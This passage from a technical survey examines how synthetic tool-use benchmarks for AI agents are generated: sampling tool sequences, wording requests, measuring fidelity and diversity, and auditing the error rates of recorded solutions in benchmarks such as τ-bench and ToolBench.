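They offer two remedies. The first is to count the paths ahead before each step. If ℓ(s, k) is the number of paths of k steps that start at node s, the walk moves from s to a successor s′ with probability ℓ(s′, k − 1) / ℓ(s, k), which makes all paths of k steps equally likely. The second is meant for covering a checklist of items. The program picks an item from the list, then picks at random among the paths that go through it. It sets the probability of picking each item so that the item least likely to be covered has the highest possible chance of being covered.

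Following that last rule literally can remove all randomness. Dana's path goes through all five of the shop's tools, so if reaching every tool were the only objective, the best strategy would be to generate Dana's task every time. Gaudel and colleagues prevent this by giving every item a minimum chance of selection.

Agent pipelines have mostly modified the walk to ensure that every tool in a sequence can run. *EnvFactory (2026)*, which builds environments for training agents, uses a program to check that each of a tool's required inputs is something the user can provide or an earlier tool has produced before adding the tool. If an input is missing, the program searches backwards through the graph, up to three levels, for a tool that produces it. This prevents sequences that try to refund an unknown order, but it doesn't make rarely visited tools more likely to appear.

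Tasks drawn from even a very small graph can miss a tool, as Gallot and Jourdain show in *De l’outil au scénario* ("From tool to scenario"). Their pipeline generated tests for a weather agent with seven tools based on data from Météo-France, the French weather service. The graph has a node for each tool, one for the user's turn and one for the end of the conversation, with 57 arrows between them. A language model assigned a probability to each arrow, producing a first-order Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current one. The pipeline produced 50 tasks from 500 random walks, and these covered six of the seven tools.

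The missing tool explains the terms and colours used in weather warnings. Gallot and Jourdain attribute its absence to the model's estimate that only 4% of user turns lead to it, but this is probably not the whole explanation. If each of 50 walks had one chance to reach the tool, the probability that all of them would miss it is 0.96^50, or 13%. But the walks they kept average 11.7 nodes and the tasks average 5.7 tool calls, so a typical walk returns to the user several times. With three chances per walk, the probability falls to about 0.2%. Another language model screened the finished scenarios and rejected most of them (Gallot and Jourdain give both 63% and 90%), and it may well have removed the ones that used this tool.

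Either way, a program that checked the list of tools at the end could have closed the gap with one more task. Gallot and Jourdain acknowledge that their method does not formally guarantee coverage. They also note that, because the chain has no memory, the walk may look up a town's coordinates again when the agent already has them. Each step is possible, but the whole conversation makes little sense, so the screening model rejects it.

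A walk along arrows cannot reach a tool that has none. *ParaAgent (2026)*, a system for training agents to use tools in parallel, has a graph of 50,011 tools and 147,503 arrows. Language models voted on which arrows to include, and 16,991 of the tools (34%) have none. A builder could cover every arrow and still leave these tools untested. Ammann and Offutt avoid this by defining edge coverage to require every path of length up to one, which includes single nodes. Rechtberger and colleagues count only the arrows, so a builder who reports "100% edge coverage" should state which definition applies. Under either definition, coverage excludes real dependencies that the models voted down.

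### How TASTE samples sequences

Systematic enumeration works well if most of the listed sequences make sense. In customer service few do. When Keren and colleagues drew airline tools uniformly at random, only 6.7% of the sequences were plausible in the judgement of Gemini-3-Flash, their validator. TASTE therefore has no fixed graph, and instead learns from the validator's judgements which tools can follow which:

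1. The validator judges the gold sequences of an existing benchmark. The program counts every three-tool stretch from the plausible ones in a table C⁺. For implausible sequences, the validator marks where the problem lies, and only the stretches that end there go into a second table, C⁻.
2. A sampler builds a new sequence one tool at a time, the validator judges it, and the program updates the tables. This happens up to 3,000 times.
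3. The trained sampler produces 2,000 different sequences of up to 15 calls.
4. A clustering method, K-medoids, divides them into as many groups as the benchmark needs tasks and picks the most central sequence of each group.
5. A model writes a task for each chosen sequence, a verifier tests the task, and further model calls make it harder.

The sampler looks at the two previous tools, here written c, and gives each possible next tool t a score from each table:

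S⁺(t | c) = (C⁺(c, t) + 0.1) / (C⁺(c) + 0.1 × n)

C⁺(c, t) is the number of times t followed c in plausible sequences, C⁺(c) is the total for all tools after c, and n is the number of tools. S⁻ is the same calculation for the implausible table. The probability of choosing t is then proportional to

(S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)^w)^T

The weight w, which Keren and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the negative evidence counts. The exponent T starts at 3 and falls towards 1 during training, which makes the choice less concentrated on the best-supported tools.

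Suppose the shop's agent has just called `get_order` and `cancel_order`. At this point, the validator has accepted `issue_refund` eight times, has rejected a second `cancel_order` eight times, and has never judged the other three tools. With T at 1, the ratio of the two scores is 81 for the refund, 1/81 for the second cancellation and 1 for each of the others. The sampler chooses the refund 96% of the time, each untried tool about 1% of the time, and the second cancellation almost never. It therefore avoids combinations the validator has rejected but keeps trying those it hasn't judged, which helps it find sequences missing from the original benchmark.

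K-medoids needs a measure of how different two sequences are. TASTE uses an edit distance, which is the smallest total weight of the edits that turn one sequence into the other. Adding or removing a call has a weight of 1, as does swapping a tool that reads data for one that changes it. Swapping two tools of the same type has a weight of 0.66, or 0.33 if their names also begin with the same word, as `get_order` and `get_user` do. Keren and colleagues found that these weights gave more coherent groups than the plain edit distance. But the measure depends on how the programmers named their tools, and picking the most central sequence of each group passes over unusual ones by design. This step doesn't ensure that every tool or every pair appears in the final set.

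The trained sampler raised the share of plausible sequences from 6.7% to 86.7%. Every rate Keren and colleagues report for this experiment is a multiple of one thirtieth, so the samples may have been as small as 30, but the increase is too large for that to matter much. More importantly, the same validator, Gemini-3-Flash, was used both to train the sampler and to measure its success, so the 86.7% shows that the sampler learned to produce sequences Gemini-3-Flash accepts. The experiment doesn't test whether customers would ever need those sequences.

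### How much more the generated tasks cover

Keren and colleagues compared their tasks with an equal number of corrected human-written tasks from τ²-Bench. The average edit distance between two gold sequences was up to 124% higher in their tasks, and the type-token ratio was up to 111% higher. The type-token ratio is the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams, averaged over lengths from two to six tools, and it is low when the same tool sequences recur.

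| Domain | Average length of gold sequence | Edit distance, gold sequences | Edit distance, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 2.84 → 11.36 | 3.76 → 8.42 (+124%) | 5.20 → 8.34 (+60%) |
| Retail | 4.82 → 10.66 | 4.89 → 7.07 (+45%) | 4.18 → 6.70 (+60%) |
| Telecom | 4.53 → 6.50 | 4.32 → 5.50 (+27%) | 6.63 → 7.05 (+6%) |

Each cell gives the human-written tasks first and the generated ones second. The edit distance exaggerates the gain because the generated sequences are much longer, and long sequences have more room to differ. Divided by the average length, the distance falls in all three domains, including from 1.32 to 0.74 in the airline domain. The type-token ratio is better evidence because longer sequences usually repeat more, which would tend to lower it. But the ratio for pairs of tools fell slightly in the retail domain, from 0.15 to 0.12.

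The airline has 14 tools, which makes 196 ordered pairs if a tool may follow itself. The human-written gold sequences contain 20 of these pairs and the generated ones contain 133, so coverage of pairs rose from 10% to 68%. Coverage of three-tool sequences rose from under 1% to 12%. By the formula for random draws, drawing the same number of pairs uniformly would have covered about 182 of the 196. The validator's judgements therefore reduced coverage somewhat but led to sequences that make more sense. Some of the 63 missing pairs are presumably impossible or pointless, and others may be things customers do that Gemini-3-Flash found odd, but we can't tell from the count which are which.

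A simpler method is to ask a strong model for a list of varied sequences. Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna for 100 airline sequences and compared them with 100 of the same lengths from TASTE's sampler. TASTE produced 68 distinct sequences and GPT-6 Luna produced 56. The average edit distances were close (3.51 for TASTE and 3.34 for GPT-6 Luna), but TASTE had a much higher type-token ratio (0.84 against 0.49), so GPT-6 Luna was reusing the same stretches of calls more often. However, GPT-6 Luna spread its calls more evenly over the individual tools, with a normalised entropy of 0.904 against TASTE's 0.865, where 1 means that all tools appear equally often.

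This comparison consists of one run, and Keren and colleagues didn't check the sequences for plausibility or turn them into tasks. The edit distances are also far below the 8.42 of the finished airline tasks, which suggests the sequences were much shorter. The sampler seems to produce more varied combinations than a plain prompt, but the evidence doesn't show how large the advantage would be in a complete benchmark.

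All these figures describe gold sequences, and an agent may take another route. Keren and colleagues also examined successful runs, taking the shortest one for each task and using the gold sequence where no agent succeeded. On the human-written airline tasks, these runs contain 41 different pairs of tools, twice as many as the gold sequences. The gain in edit distance shrinks from 124% to 60% in the airline domain and from 27% to 6% in telecom. The telecom gold sequences list only calls that change something, so comparing them ignored the lookups that agents already made on the human-written tasks. The shortest successful runs also leave out detours and failed attempts. For example, if an agent answering Dana's request first refunds the wrong order, neither count includes that combination of tools.

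### Coverage and representativeness

Keren and colleagues want a benchmark's tasks to be varied and to reflect common patterns of tool use. K-medoids serves both aims to some extent, because it picks central sequences from different groups. But these sequences are central only among those that TASTE sampled, and the sampler estimates what is common from 50 or 114 existing tasks, one model's judgements and a chosen distribution of lengths. In one generated retail task, before the step that makes tasks harder, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the third time claiming to have closed the previous list by accident. The sequence adds variety, and a story can be found to explain it, but few customers behave like this.

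*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks from a graph whose nodes are sections of a procedural manual, and compares ways of trading coverage against believable requests. One sampler always takes the sections it has used least. On a cabin-safety manual with 121 sections, it produced requests that combined unrelated subjects, such as turbulence and escorting passengers on the ramp. Another sampler starts from a rarely used section and tends to add its neighbours in the graph. Its requests read like a single ordinary piece of work, such as reporting a loose galley cart and having the report processed. It still favours sections that earlier tasks used little, so a builder doesn't have to give up much coverage to get believable requests. But the evidence is a few examples for each setting, and on a manual with only 12 sections the samplers produced nearly the same requests.

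Anand and colleagues raise a section's count when the sampler draws it, before they know whether the task will pass validation. About half of their scenarios passed within five rounds, and they discarded the rest. A section can therefore count as covered even if no task in the benchmark tests it. The scenarios failed mainly where the manual was ambiguous, so the gaps are likely to be in the passages that agents find hardest. Builders can avoid this by recounting after the last filter.

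Believable requests can still come in the wrong proportions. In IntellAgent, Levi and Kadar draw the first rule of each task uniformly from all the company's rules, and use the model's ratings of which rules come up together only to choose the later ones. This improves coverage, because a rare rule is as likely to start a task as a common one. But it also means the benchmark as a whole can't match the mix of real conversations, even if the ratings were perfect. Levi and Kadar claim realism only for the choice of later rules, given the first rule and the level of difficulty.

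The mix of tasks can change a score considerably. If an agent handles 95% of parcel questions and 50% of refunds correctly, it scores 72.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of both. In a shop where nine out of ten customers ask about parcels and the rest want refunds, it would succeed 90.5% of the time. The equal mix is better for detecting that the agent is bad at refunds, and a builder who has records of real requests can keep that mix and weight the results by how often each kind of request occurs. Without such records, the average score on a high-coverage benchmark depends on what the builder included in the checklist, and may not match the agent's success rate in use.

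## Writing a scenario and request for a known solution

A language model still has to turn each tool sequence into a request and fill in the inputs of every call. The wording of the request determines how much of the solution the agent has to work out.

### Back-Instruct

Shen and colleagues introduced this step in TaskBench under the name Back-Instruct, with GPT-4 as the generator. A program samples a piece of the tool graph, written (T, D), where T is a set of tools and D the arrows between them. The piece may be a single tool, a chain or a branching structure, with at most ten tools. GPT-4 then takes two steps:

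1. (T, D) → I. From the tools and arrows, it writes the user's request I.
2. (T, D), I → P, G. From the tools, the arrows and the request, it writes a list of steps P and the recorded solution G, in which every call has its inputs.

A critic, either a program or another model call, then compares the result with the sampled tools and arrows and discards tasks that don't match.

The sampled piece contains no file names, dates or amounts, so the request has to include them, but GPT-4 sometimes left them out. One faulty request is for a summary of a long text and a picture of its main idea, but it doesn't include the text. A program that only compares tools and arrows would accept this task, although no agent could complete it.

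Shen and colleagues tested what the graph contributed by comparing Back-Instruct with two other methods. One gave GPT-4 the tools without the arrows between them. The other, free generation, gave GPT-4 descriptions of all the tools and some handmade examples, and had it choose the tools itself. Three experts rated a random sample of 50 tasks from 1 to 5.

| Method | Naturalness | Complexity | Alignment | Overall |
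|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-Instruct | 3.89 | 4.01 | 3.66 | 3.85 |
| Without arrows | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.62 | 3.44 |
| Free generation | 2.18 | 2.01 | 3.64 | 2.61 |

The graph made the requests look more natural and more complex, but it barely changed alignment, which is how well the recorded solution fulfils the request. This may be because GPT-4 had to turn its own request into a complete solution under all three methods, and the graph's arrows don't specify the inputs. A builder who starts from a graph still has to check the recorded solutions, since the average alignment score of 3.66 out of 5 suggests that some contain errors.

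The difference in naturalness is harder to interpret. The raters had to consider how typical the dependencies between the tools were, which favours tasks built from a graph of dependencies. In one set of examples from the appendix, free generation produced a request to colour a picture of an old newspaper, restyle it and extract its text, while Back-Instruct produced a request to turn a music file into a picture, merge it with another image, recolour the result and look for text in it. The freely generated request seems at least as likely to come from a real person, though one example can't outweigh the averages. The sample is also small. If there were 50 tasks per method and ratings varied by about one point between tasks, the 0.45 gained from the arrows would be a little over two standard errors.

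A newer pipeline, described in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026), runs the tools first and then generates a question that the results answer. It produced valid records 80.8% of the time, compared with 15% for Toucan, a pipeline that generates its questions directly. This benefit is much larger than TaskBench's alignment ratings would suggest, probably because GPT-4 filled in TaskBench's solutions without running the tools, so no error message or empty result could reveal a bad input. The new pipeline's questions also scored higher for realism and naturalness, but the judge was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so it is unclear whether people would agree.

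### One task in three wordings

Dana's kettle order shows how much the wording matters. All three messages below could accompany the same starting state, gold sequence and end state.

| Dana's message | What the agent has to work out | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm dana@example.com. Please find my customer record, list my orders, open the kettle order, cancel it and refund the $39." | Which tool each phrase refers to | It can copy steps into tool calls |
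| "I'm dana@example.com. I don't want the kettle any more, so please cancel it and give me my money back." | Which lookups it needs, which order is the kettle and how much to refund | It can plan |
| "I'm dana@example.com. I've changed my mind about my order. Can you sort it out?" | What Dana wants | It made the same guess as the generator |

The first message gives away the steps, so an agent can pass without planning. One such request in TaskBench asks the agent to download an audio file, remove the background noise, add reverb and combine the result with a second file. The recorded solution is a downloader, a noise reducer, an effects tool and a splicer. Such tasks can still separate models. GPT-4 got this one right, while GPT-3.5 and Code Llama left out the download. But the differences mostly reflect how carefully models follow instructions, so the scores are weak evidence about planning.

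The third message has the opposite problem, since Dana might want to cancel the kettle, return the lamp or exchange one of them. A sensible agent would ask which. But if the benchmark allows only one message from the user, asking counts as a failure, and an agent that cancels the kettle passes only because it guessed correctly.

The second message leaves the method open but allows only one acceptable end state, which is what a planning test needs. All three messages exercise the same tools in the same order, so their coverage counts don't reflect this difference.

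He, Dai and colleagues (2025) varied the wording of requests in *TRAJECT-Bench* while keeping the tools fixed. For sets of tool calls that don't depend on each other, they paired each set with a direct request and an indirect one. The direct request might ask the agent to sort hotels by review score, while the indirect one asks for hotels with a "good record". They report that models struggle to infer the right tools from indirect requests.

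This design is a good way to measure how much of a score depends on leaked steps. But a "good record" could also refer to safety or cleanliness, so a lower score on indirect requests may partly reflect ambiguity. He et al. used model checks and human inspection to reduce this ambiguity. A builder could go further by asking several people to solve each indirect request and keeping only the requests they solve the same way.

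### Rewriting requests to hide the steps

In MCP-Bench, Wang and colleagues have o4-mini write an explicit task and then make it vaguer. To pass the model's filter, an explicit task must score at least 9 out of 10 for solvability but only 5 for usefulness, so the filter is much stricter about whether an agent can do the task than about whether anyone would want it done.

o4-mini then rewrites the surviving tasks as conversational requests that keep the goal and leave out tool names and steps. Where a task needs exact inputs, as in scientific calculations, the rewritten request keeps all the numbers. Because the rewriting comes after the filter, the solvability rating applies to a text that the agent never sees. Human inspectors can catch a request that has become impossible or unclear, but the high rating doesn't rule it out. The model that scores the agents sees both versions. If the rewriting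 drops a requirement, an agent may lose points for ignoring something that nobody told it.

A request can also reveal the tools without naming them. One MCP-Bench user wants a week of hiking and camping that starts and ends in Denver, and asks for park alerts, visitor centre hours, campsites, events, elevation changes and turn-by-turn directions. The tools include `getAlerts`, `getVisitorCenters`, `getCampgrounds`, `getEvents`, `maps_elevation` and `maps_directions`, so an agent could match nearly every item to a tool. The task is still hard, because the agent has to combine the results into a plan and ignore more than 100 tools from ten unrelated servers. But a request for "a good week of camping near Denver" would be a much better test of whether the agent can work out what a trip requires.

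The hiker also insists on real data because friends expect concrete facts. The example that Wang and colleagues show alongside it, a request about melanoma research, ends almost the same way, with a team that needs concrete evidence. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but if this wording recurs throughout the benchmark, it probably comes from the generator or its instructions. Repeated wording like this may make the tasks easier for the model that wrote them.

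In *MCP-AgentBench*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask from the start for requests that state only the user's goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet receives a set of servers and one of six patterns of tool use, such as a single call or a series of dependent calls across several servers. It selects the tools, invents a user with a profession and a way of speaking, and describes the situation and what the user wants. If the tools don't suit the pattern, the model may decline instead of forcing a story onto unrelated tools. A second prompt tells it to write the message in character, without mentioning tools or explaining how to do the task. People checked the requests, and the finished benchmark has 600.

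The instructions require the message to leave the method to the agent but still imply the chosen pattern of calls. The message must also contain all the necessary information, because the user never replies. This probably helps explain why the requests are long, most often 800 to 1,000 characters, compared with about 100 for Dana's goal-only message.

To find bad tasks, a model attempts each request five times, and experts review the requests with a pass rate below 20%, meaning those it failed every time. They can then rewrite the request or correct the reference answer. This finds unclear requests efficiently, but the model will usually complete a request that gives away its steps, so only the earlier human check can catch that flaw. Guo, Xu and colleagues record a reference answer but no gold sequence, so any route to the answer counts.

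Goal-only wording also tests whether an agent recognizes that it needs a tool. With its built-in tool calling, Claude 4 Sonnet passed 61% of the single-call tasks on one server but 74% of those where it had to choose among several servers. Guo, Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's habit of answering simpler questions from memory.

### How generated requests differ from human ones

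*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) directly compares generated and human-written reading comprehension questions. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two human-written datasets: CondaQA, which tests reasoning about negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. Prompts based on the original instructions for human writers worked badly. After several rounds of changes, one of the three researchers judged that 72.8% of the generated negation questions and 88.7% of the quantity questions followed the guidelines.

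Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared generated and human-written questions and slightly preferred the generated ones. For quantities, they chose the generated question in 25.0% of cases and the human one in 18.8%, and called the rest ties. But the generated questions were easier. All five models tested scored higher on them, by 17 to 24 points for quantities and by up to 14 points for negation.

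Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated items follow the guidelines closely, while human writers interpret them more freely and add their own touches. The human-written negation questions were also significantly longer than the generated ones.

The difference for quantities probably overstates the effect of human authorship. DROP's original writers had to produce questions that an older model couldn't answer, but GPT-4-Turbo did not. Gill and colleagues also kept a generated question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer, which removes unclear questions but probably some hard ones too. Their human-written sample was also unusually difficult. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.3 on it but 84.3 on the larger human-written set, and Llama-3.3 scored 50.5 and 70.9. The two models scored only about 7 and 4 points higher on the generated questions than on the larger set.

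The ranking of models also changed. Llama-3.3 ranked first of five on groups of related negation questions in the human-written set and last on those in the generated one. A model had to answer every question in a group correctly to solve it. Judging from the percentages, there were only 43 human-written groups and 44 generated ones, and Llama-3.3 solved 22 of the former and 16 of the latter, so this reversal could be chance.

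The size of these effects won't carry over to agents, because GPT-4-Turbo is an old model and reading comprehension differs from tool use. More generally, reviewers can approve a question without noticing that it is too easy, and a filter that selects for clear, orderly requests may remove the difficult ones.

Logs from real users point to another difference. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, analysed a large collection of them and describe three habits:

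- People put several simple wishes into one message.
- They leave out things they have already said, or refer to them with a word like "it".
- They move between tasks, follow-up questions, explanations and small talk.

By their count, the agent has to recover information from the conversation in 15.7% of BFCL v3, a widely used tool-calling benchmark, and in none of six other benchmarks. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) similarly argues that most tool-use benchmarks assume idealised users, and it bases its own user profiles and behaviour on real conversations with language models.

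Solution-first generation encourages complete requests, because the generator has to supply an input for every call in the recorded solution. A real logged-in customer might just write "cancel the kettle pls" and expect the shop to know who she is.

Yu and colleagues used the logs to build WildToolBench, which has 256 conversations of four tasks each. None of the 57 models they tested completed all four tasks in more than 15% of the conversations. Much of this low rate comes from requiring success on all four tasks. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, solved 61% of the individual tasks, and four independent tasks at that rate would all succeed about 14% of the time, close to its actual 14.5%. Its decline within conversations is more informative. It solved 78% of first tasks but only 50% of fourth ones, as one would expect if relying on earlier messages makes tasks harder. The leading models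 in the test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Language models wrote WildToolBench's tasks using examples from the logs, and people checked them, so the benchmark isn't a sample of real requests either. Every conversation contains hidden information, and the four types of task are equally common, which is unlikely to match the logs. The benchmark is useful for testing whether agents can cope with these habits, but its average score doesn't estimate how often they would succeed with real users.

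### Measuring the distance from real data

A builder who has some real data can measure how far the generated tasks depart from it. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026, a different team from MCP-Bench's) proposes measures of three properties. Validity is the share of tasks whose recorded calls or outputs accomplish the request, as judged by a model or by fixed rules. This sense of validity is narrower than the one used in the rest of this subject, because it covers only whether each task is correct. Fidelity is how closely the generated data resemble the real data, and diversity is how varied the generated data are.

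Several fidelity measures use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

TV(p, p′) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − p′ᵢ|

In the shop example, 90% of real requests are about parcels and 10% are about refunds. If a generated benchmark has equal numbers of both, its distance from the real requests is ½ (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, where 0 would be a perfect match. The same formula can compare how often each tool appears.

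To compare the order of calls, SynAE looks at which tool comes next after a given stretch c of earlier calls:

Σ n(c) × TV(ω(· | c), ω′(· | c))

Here ω and ω′ are the shares of each possible next tool in the real and generated data, and n(c) is how many times the stretch occurs in the real data. A stretch that occurs only in the generated data has n(c) = 0 and adds nothing, so detecting invented sequences requires other measures.

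SynAE converts the text of each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Precision is roughly the share of generated requests that lie close to a real one, and recall is the share of real requests that lie close to a generated one. A set with high precision and low recall has believable requests but misses much of what users ask for.

One measure of diversity is the entropy of the mix of request types, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is 0.33 for the shop's real requests and 0.69, the maximum for two types, for the generated set's equal split. The generated set is more diverse because it departs from the real mix.

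The other is the Vendi score, which needs no categories. It starts from a table of how similar each pair of the m tasks is, divides the table by m and takes its eigenvalues λ:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score can be read as the effective number of different tasks. If four requests consist of two pairs of duplicates, and the pairs have nothing in common with each other, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is 2.

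Wang, Maddi and colleagues tested the measures by damaging data in controlled ways. In one test, they hid each token (a word or part of a word) of a request with probability p and had a model fill the gaps. As p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the requests became more diverse, but precision fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0 because many of them no longer resembled any original request. Recall mostly stayed above 0.7, so the generated set still covered much of the range of the originals. The rewriting in MCP-Bench may not reduce precision in this way, because it is supposed to preserve the goal and the numbers, whereas replacing random words can change the city or the activity that the user asks about.

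Duplicating one conversation many times lowered both diversity and fidelity, so the two don't always trade off. The case study also shows this. Wang, Maddi and colleagues took T1, a benchmark in which users look for tourist attractions, and removed 90% of the conversations about half of the attraction types. They then tried to restore the variety, first by swapping keywords and then by using NVIDIA's data generation tool, NeMo, with different models.

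| Data | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced T1 data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Keyword swapping | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| NeMo with Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| NeMo with Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| NeMo with GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The complete T1 data had a diversity of 0.72. Keyword swapping came fairly close to that but made many tasks invalid. For example, it could turn a request for art into one for sport while a later message still offered museums or concerts. GPT-4o-mini restored nearly all the diversity with little loss of fidelity, so a better generator can avoid much of the trade-off between the two.

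These scores are averages of several rescaled measures, so a fidelity of 0.94 doesn't mean that 94% of the tasks are realistic. The reduced data have a perfect fidelity of 1.0, which suggests that fidelity was measured against the reduced data themselves. If so, adding the missing attraction types lowers the fidelity score even though it brings the data closer to the complete set. Similarly, if a shop's logs come only from customers who used its chat window, a generated set that added other customers' requests would look less faithful.

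SynAE also checks whether the real and generated tasks rank agents the same way. The ranking by tool calls stayed mostly the same even when the patterns of calls had changed considerably. But the test used only three agents, built on models with about 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and almost any reasonable set of tasks would rank them in the same order.

The "real" data in all these experiments came from benchmarks: T1, ACPBench (a set of planning problems) and part of BFCL v3. These data are enough to show that the measures respond to known damage, but high fidelity here means only that the generated tasks resemble an existing benchmark. A generated set that matched BFCL v3 perfectly would also copy its users, who, by Yu and colleagues' count, rarely require the agent to recover information from the conversation.

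## Checking that the recorded solution is right

A generated request can read like a real one and still have a wrong recorded solution. A mistake in the request, the inputs or the starting state can make the recorded solution differ from what the user asked for.

### How a known solution goes wrong

Sometimes the request leaves out something the solution needs. *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks for the weather in "a specific location" without naming it. The recorded call looks up San Francisco. An agent could match that call only by luck, and a careful agent would ask which location the user meant.

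In other tasks, the request gives the detail but the solution contradicts it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) traces many such errors to programs that picked a value at random for the request and then picked again for the solution. In the shop example, Dana would ask to cancel her kettle order, but the solution would cancel her lamp order.

A task can also have several right solutions when the answer key records only one. Suppose Dana has accidentally ordered the same kettle twice and wants to cancel one of the orders. Cancelling either would satisfy her, but the answer key holds a single end state. A final-state check accepts any route to that state, but it fails an agent that cancels the other order. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends accepting every state that a successful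 agent could reach. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead excludes scenarios with several equally valid paths. This makes scoring more consistent, but it removes tasks that leave the agent a free choice, as real requests often do.

Other solutions break the organisation's own rules, for example by issuing a forbidden refund. If a language model simulates the tools, they can also behave incorrectly. For example, `cancel_order` might report success for an order that has already shipped, and the benchmark would then record an end state that the real shop could never reach.

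### Error rates in generated tasks

Iskander and colleagues used ChatGPT to check two datasets it had helped make, ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, for six kinds of error. A request could lack details, combine unrelated demands or ask for something the tools can't do. The recorded calls could have wrong or missing inputs, omit a necessary step or include an unnecessary one. ChatGPT flagged at least one error in 84.0% of ToolBench's 125,000 training items and in 44.8% of ToolAlpaca's 4,200.

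The researchers also annotated 50 items from each dataset by hand, which allows a rough correction. In the ToolBench sample, 89% of the flagged items had an error, and 95% of the faulty items were flagged. The true error rate would then be about 84.0 × 0.89 / 0.95 = 79%. The same calculation gives about 37% for ToolAlpaca. Some of these errors are unnecessary calls, which may still lead to the right answer. Wrong inputs are more serious, and after the correction they affect about a third of the items in each dataset.

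ToolBench's test items contain requests but no recorded calls. Iskander and colleagues read 674 of them, repaired what they could and kept 420. One request they had to rewrite asked for both classic films for a family evening and the latest versions of three programming languages.

Recent audits still find errors, even though models have improved greatly since then. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, the audit with the doubled random picks, 360 of 945 tasks (38%) had a recorded solution that contradicted the request. The most common errors were the wrong product (96 tasks) and the wrong number of days in a weather forecast (91). Some solutions ignored conditions such as "if it is in stock". Many of these errors came from ordinary bugs in code, which a better language model would not have prevented. The audit leaves out another 146 tasks because the request doesn't determine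 the inputs, including 25 with relative dates such as "tomorrow".

Other recent figures are lower:

- Reviewers of the 580 generated tasks in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) found 101 that needed correction, or 17%.
- *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with unreliable tools, kept 88.5% of its candidates after human and automatic checks.
- In *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), which tests voice assistants, people judged 496 of 507 sampled answer keys correct, or about 98%. Most of the remaining 11 were minor cases, such as a key that named a city where the user had named a neighbourhood.

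The differences partly reflect how simple the tasks are and how the reviewers worked. The reviewers for *VoiceAgentBench* saw the recorded answer and had to confirm it, and people probably miss more errors that way than if they first work out the answer themselves. When two people independently reviewed 200 tasks for *Beyond Function Calling*, their initial verdicts differed on 8.5% of them, so an error rate of a few per cent is hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement about what counts as an error.

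### Error rates in established benchmarks

The best-known corrections to a human-written agent benchmark are to τ-bench. Princeton HAL lists problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found dozens of invalid tasks across the benchmark, and their corrected set is called τ-Bench Verified. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since incorporated users' fixes into τ³-Bench. The lower count of 8 by Keren and colleagues is for τ²-Bench and excludes minor fixes.

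Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of benchmark validity. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the check passes if and only if the agent has solved the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

τ-bench shows how large the effect can be. In 38% of its airline tasks the user wants something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes, so the correct end state is the starting state. An agent that returned only empty responses passed all of these and scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The answer keys were right about the final state, but the check couldn't distinguish a justified refusal from doing nothing.

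Errors can also make agents look worse than they are. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks for version 2.1, after which several tasks that no agent had solved turned out to be solvable.

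Newer benchmarks have the same problem. For *Veritas* (2026), a language-model agent read the checks of several benchmarks and looked for wrong results they would accept or right results they would reject. A second agent tried to refute each finding. In Agents' Last Exam, running the checks confirmed a fault in 27 of 82 tasks. In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark with hand-written checks, the checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the recorded solution with one piece removed. Some of those pieces may have been unnecessary, so some of the 36 may not be faults. MCP-Atlas uses a model as its judge, and the judge's verdict changed for 72 of 500 tasks when it was given the same input again.

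These numbers don't show that people make more errors than models do, because the count of known errors depends on how carefully people have looked for them. Thousands of developers have run τ-bench and reported what looked wrong, while few people have read most generated benchmarks as closely.

### Asking a model, and checking the form

The easiest check is to ask a language model whether the task looks right, but the result depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Iskander and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether a request contained enough detail, it agreed with the human labels on 54% of the ToolBench sample. Agreement rose to 74% when they had it list each input the tools needed and mark the missing ones. The second prompt makes the model look for specific inputs, and a program can then turn the list into a verdict.

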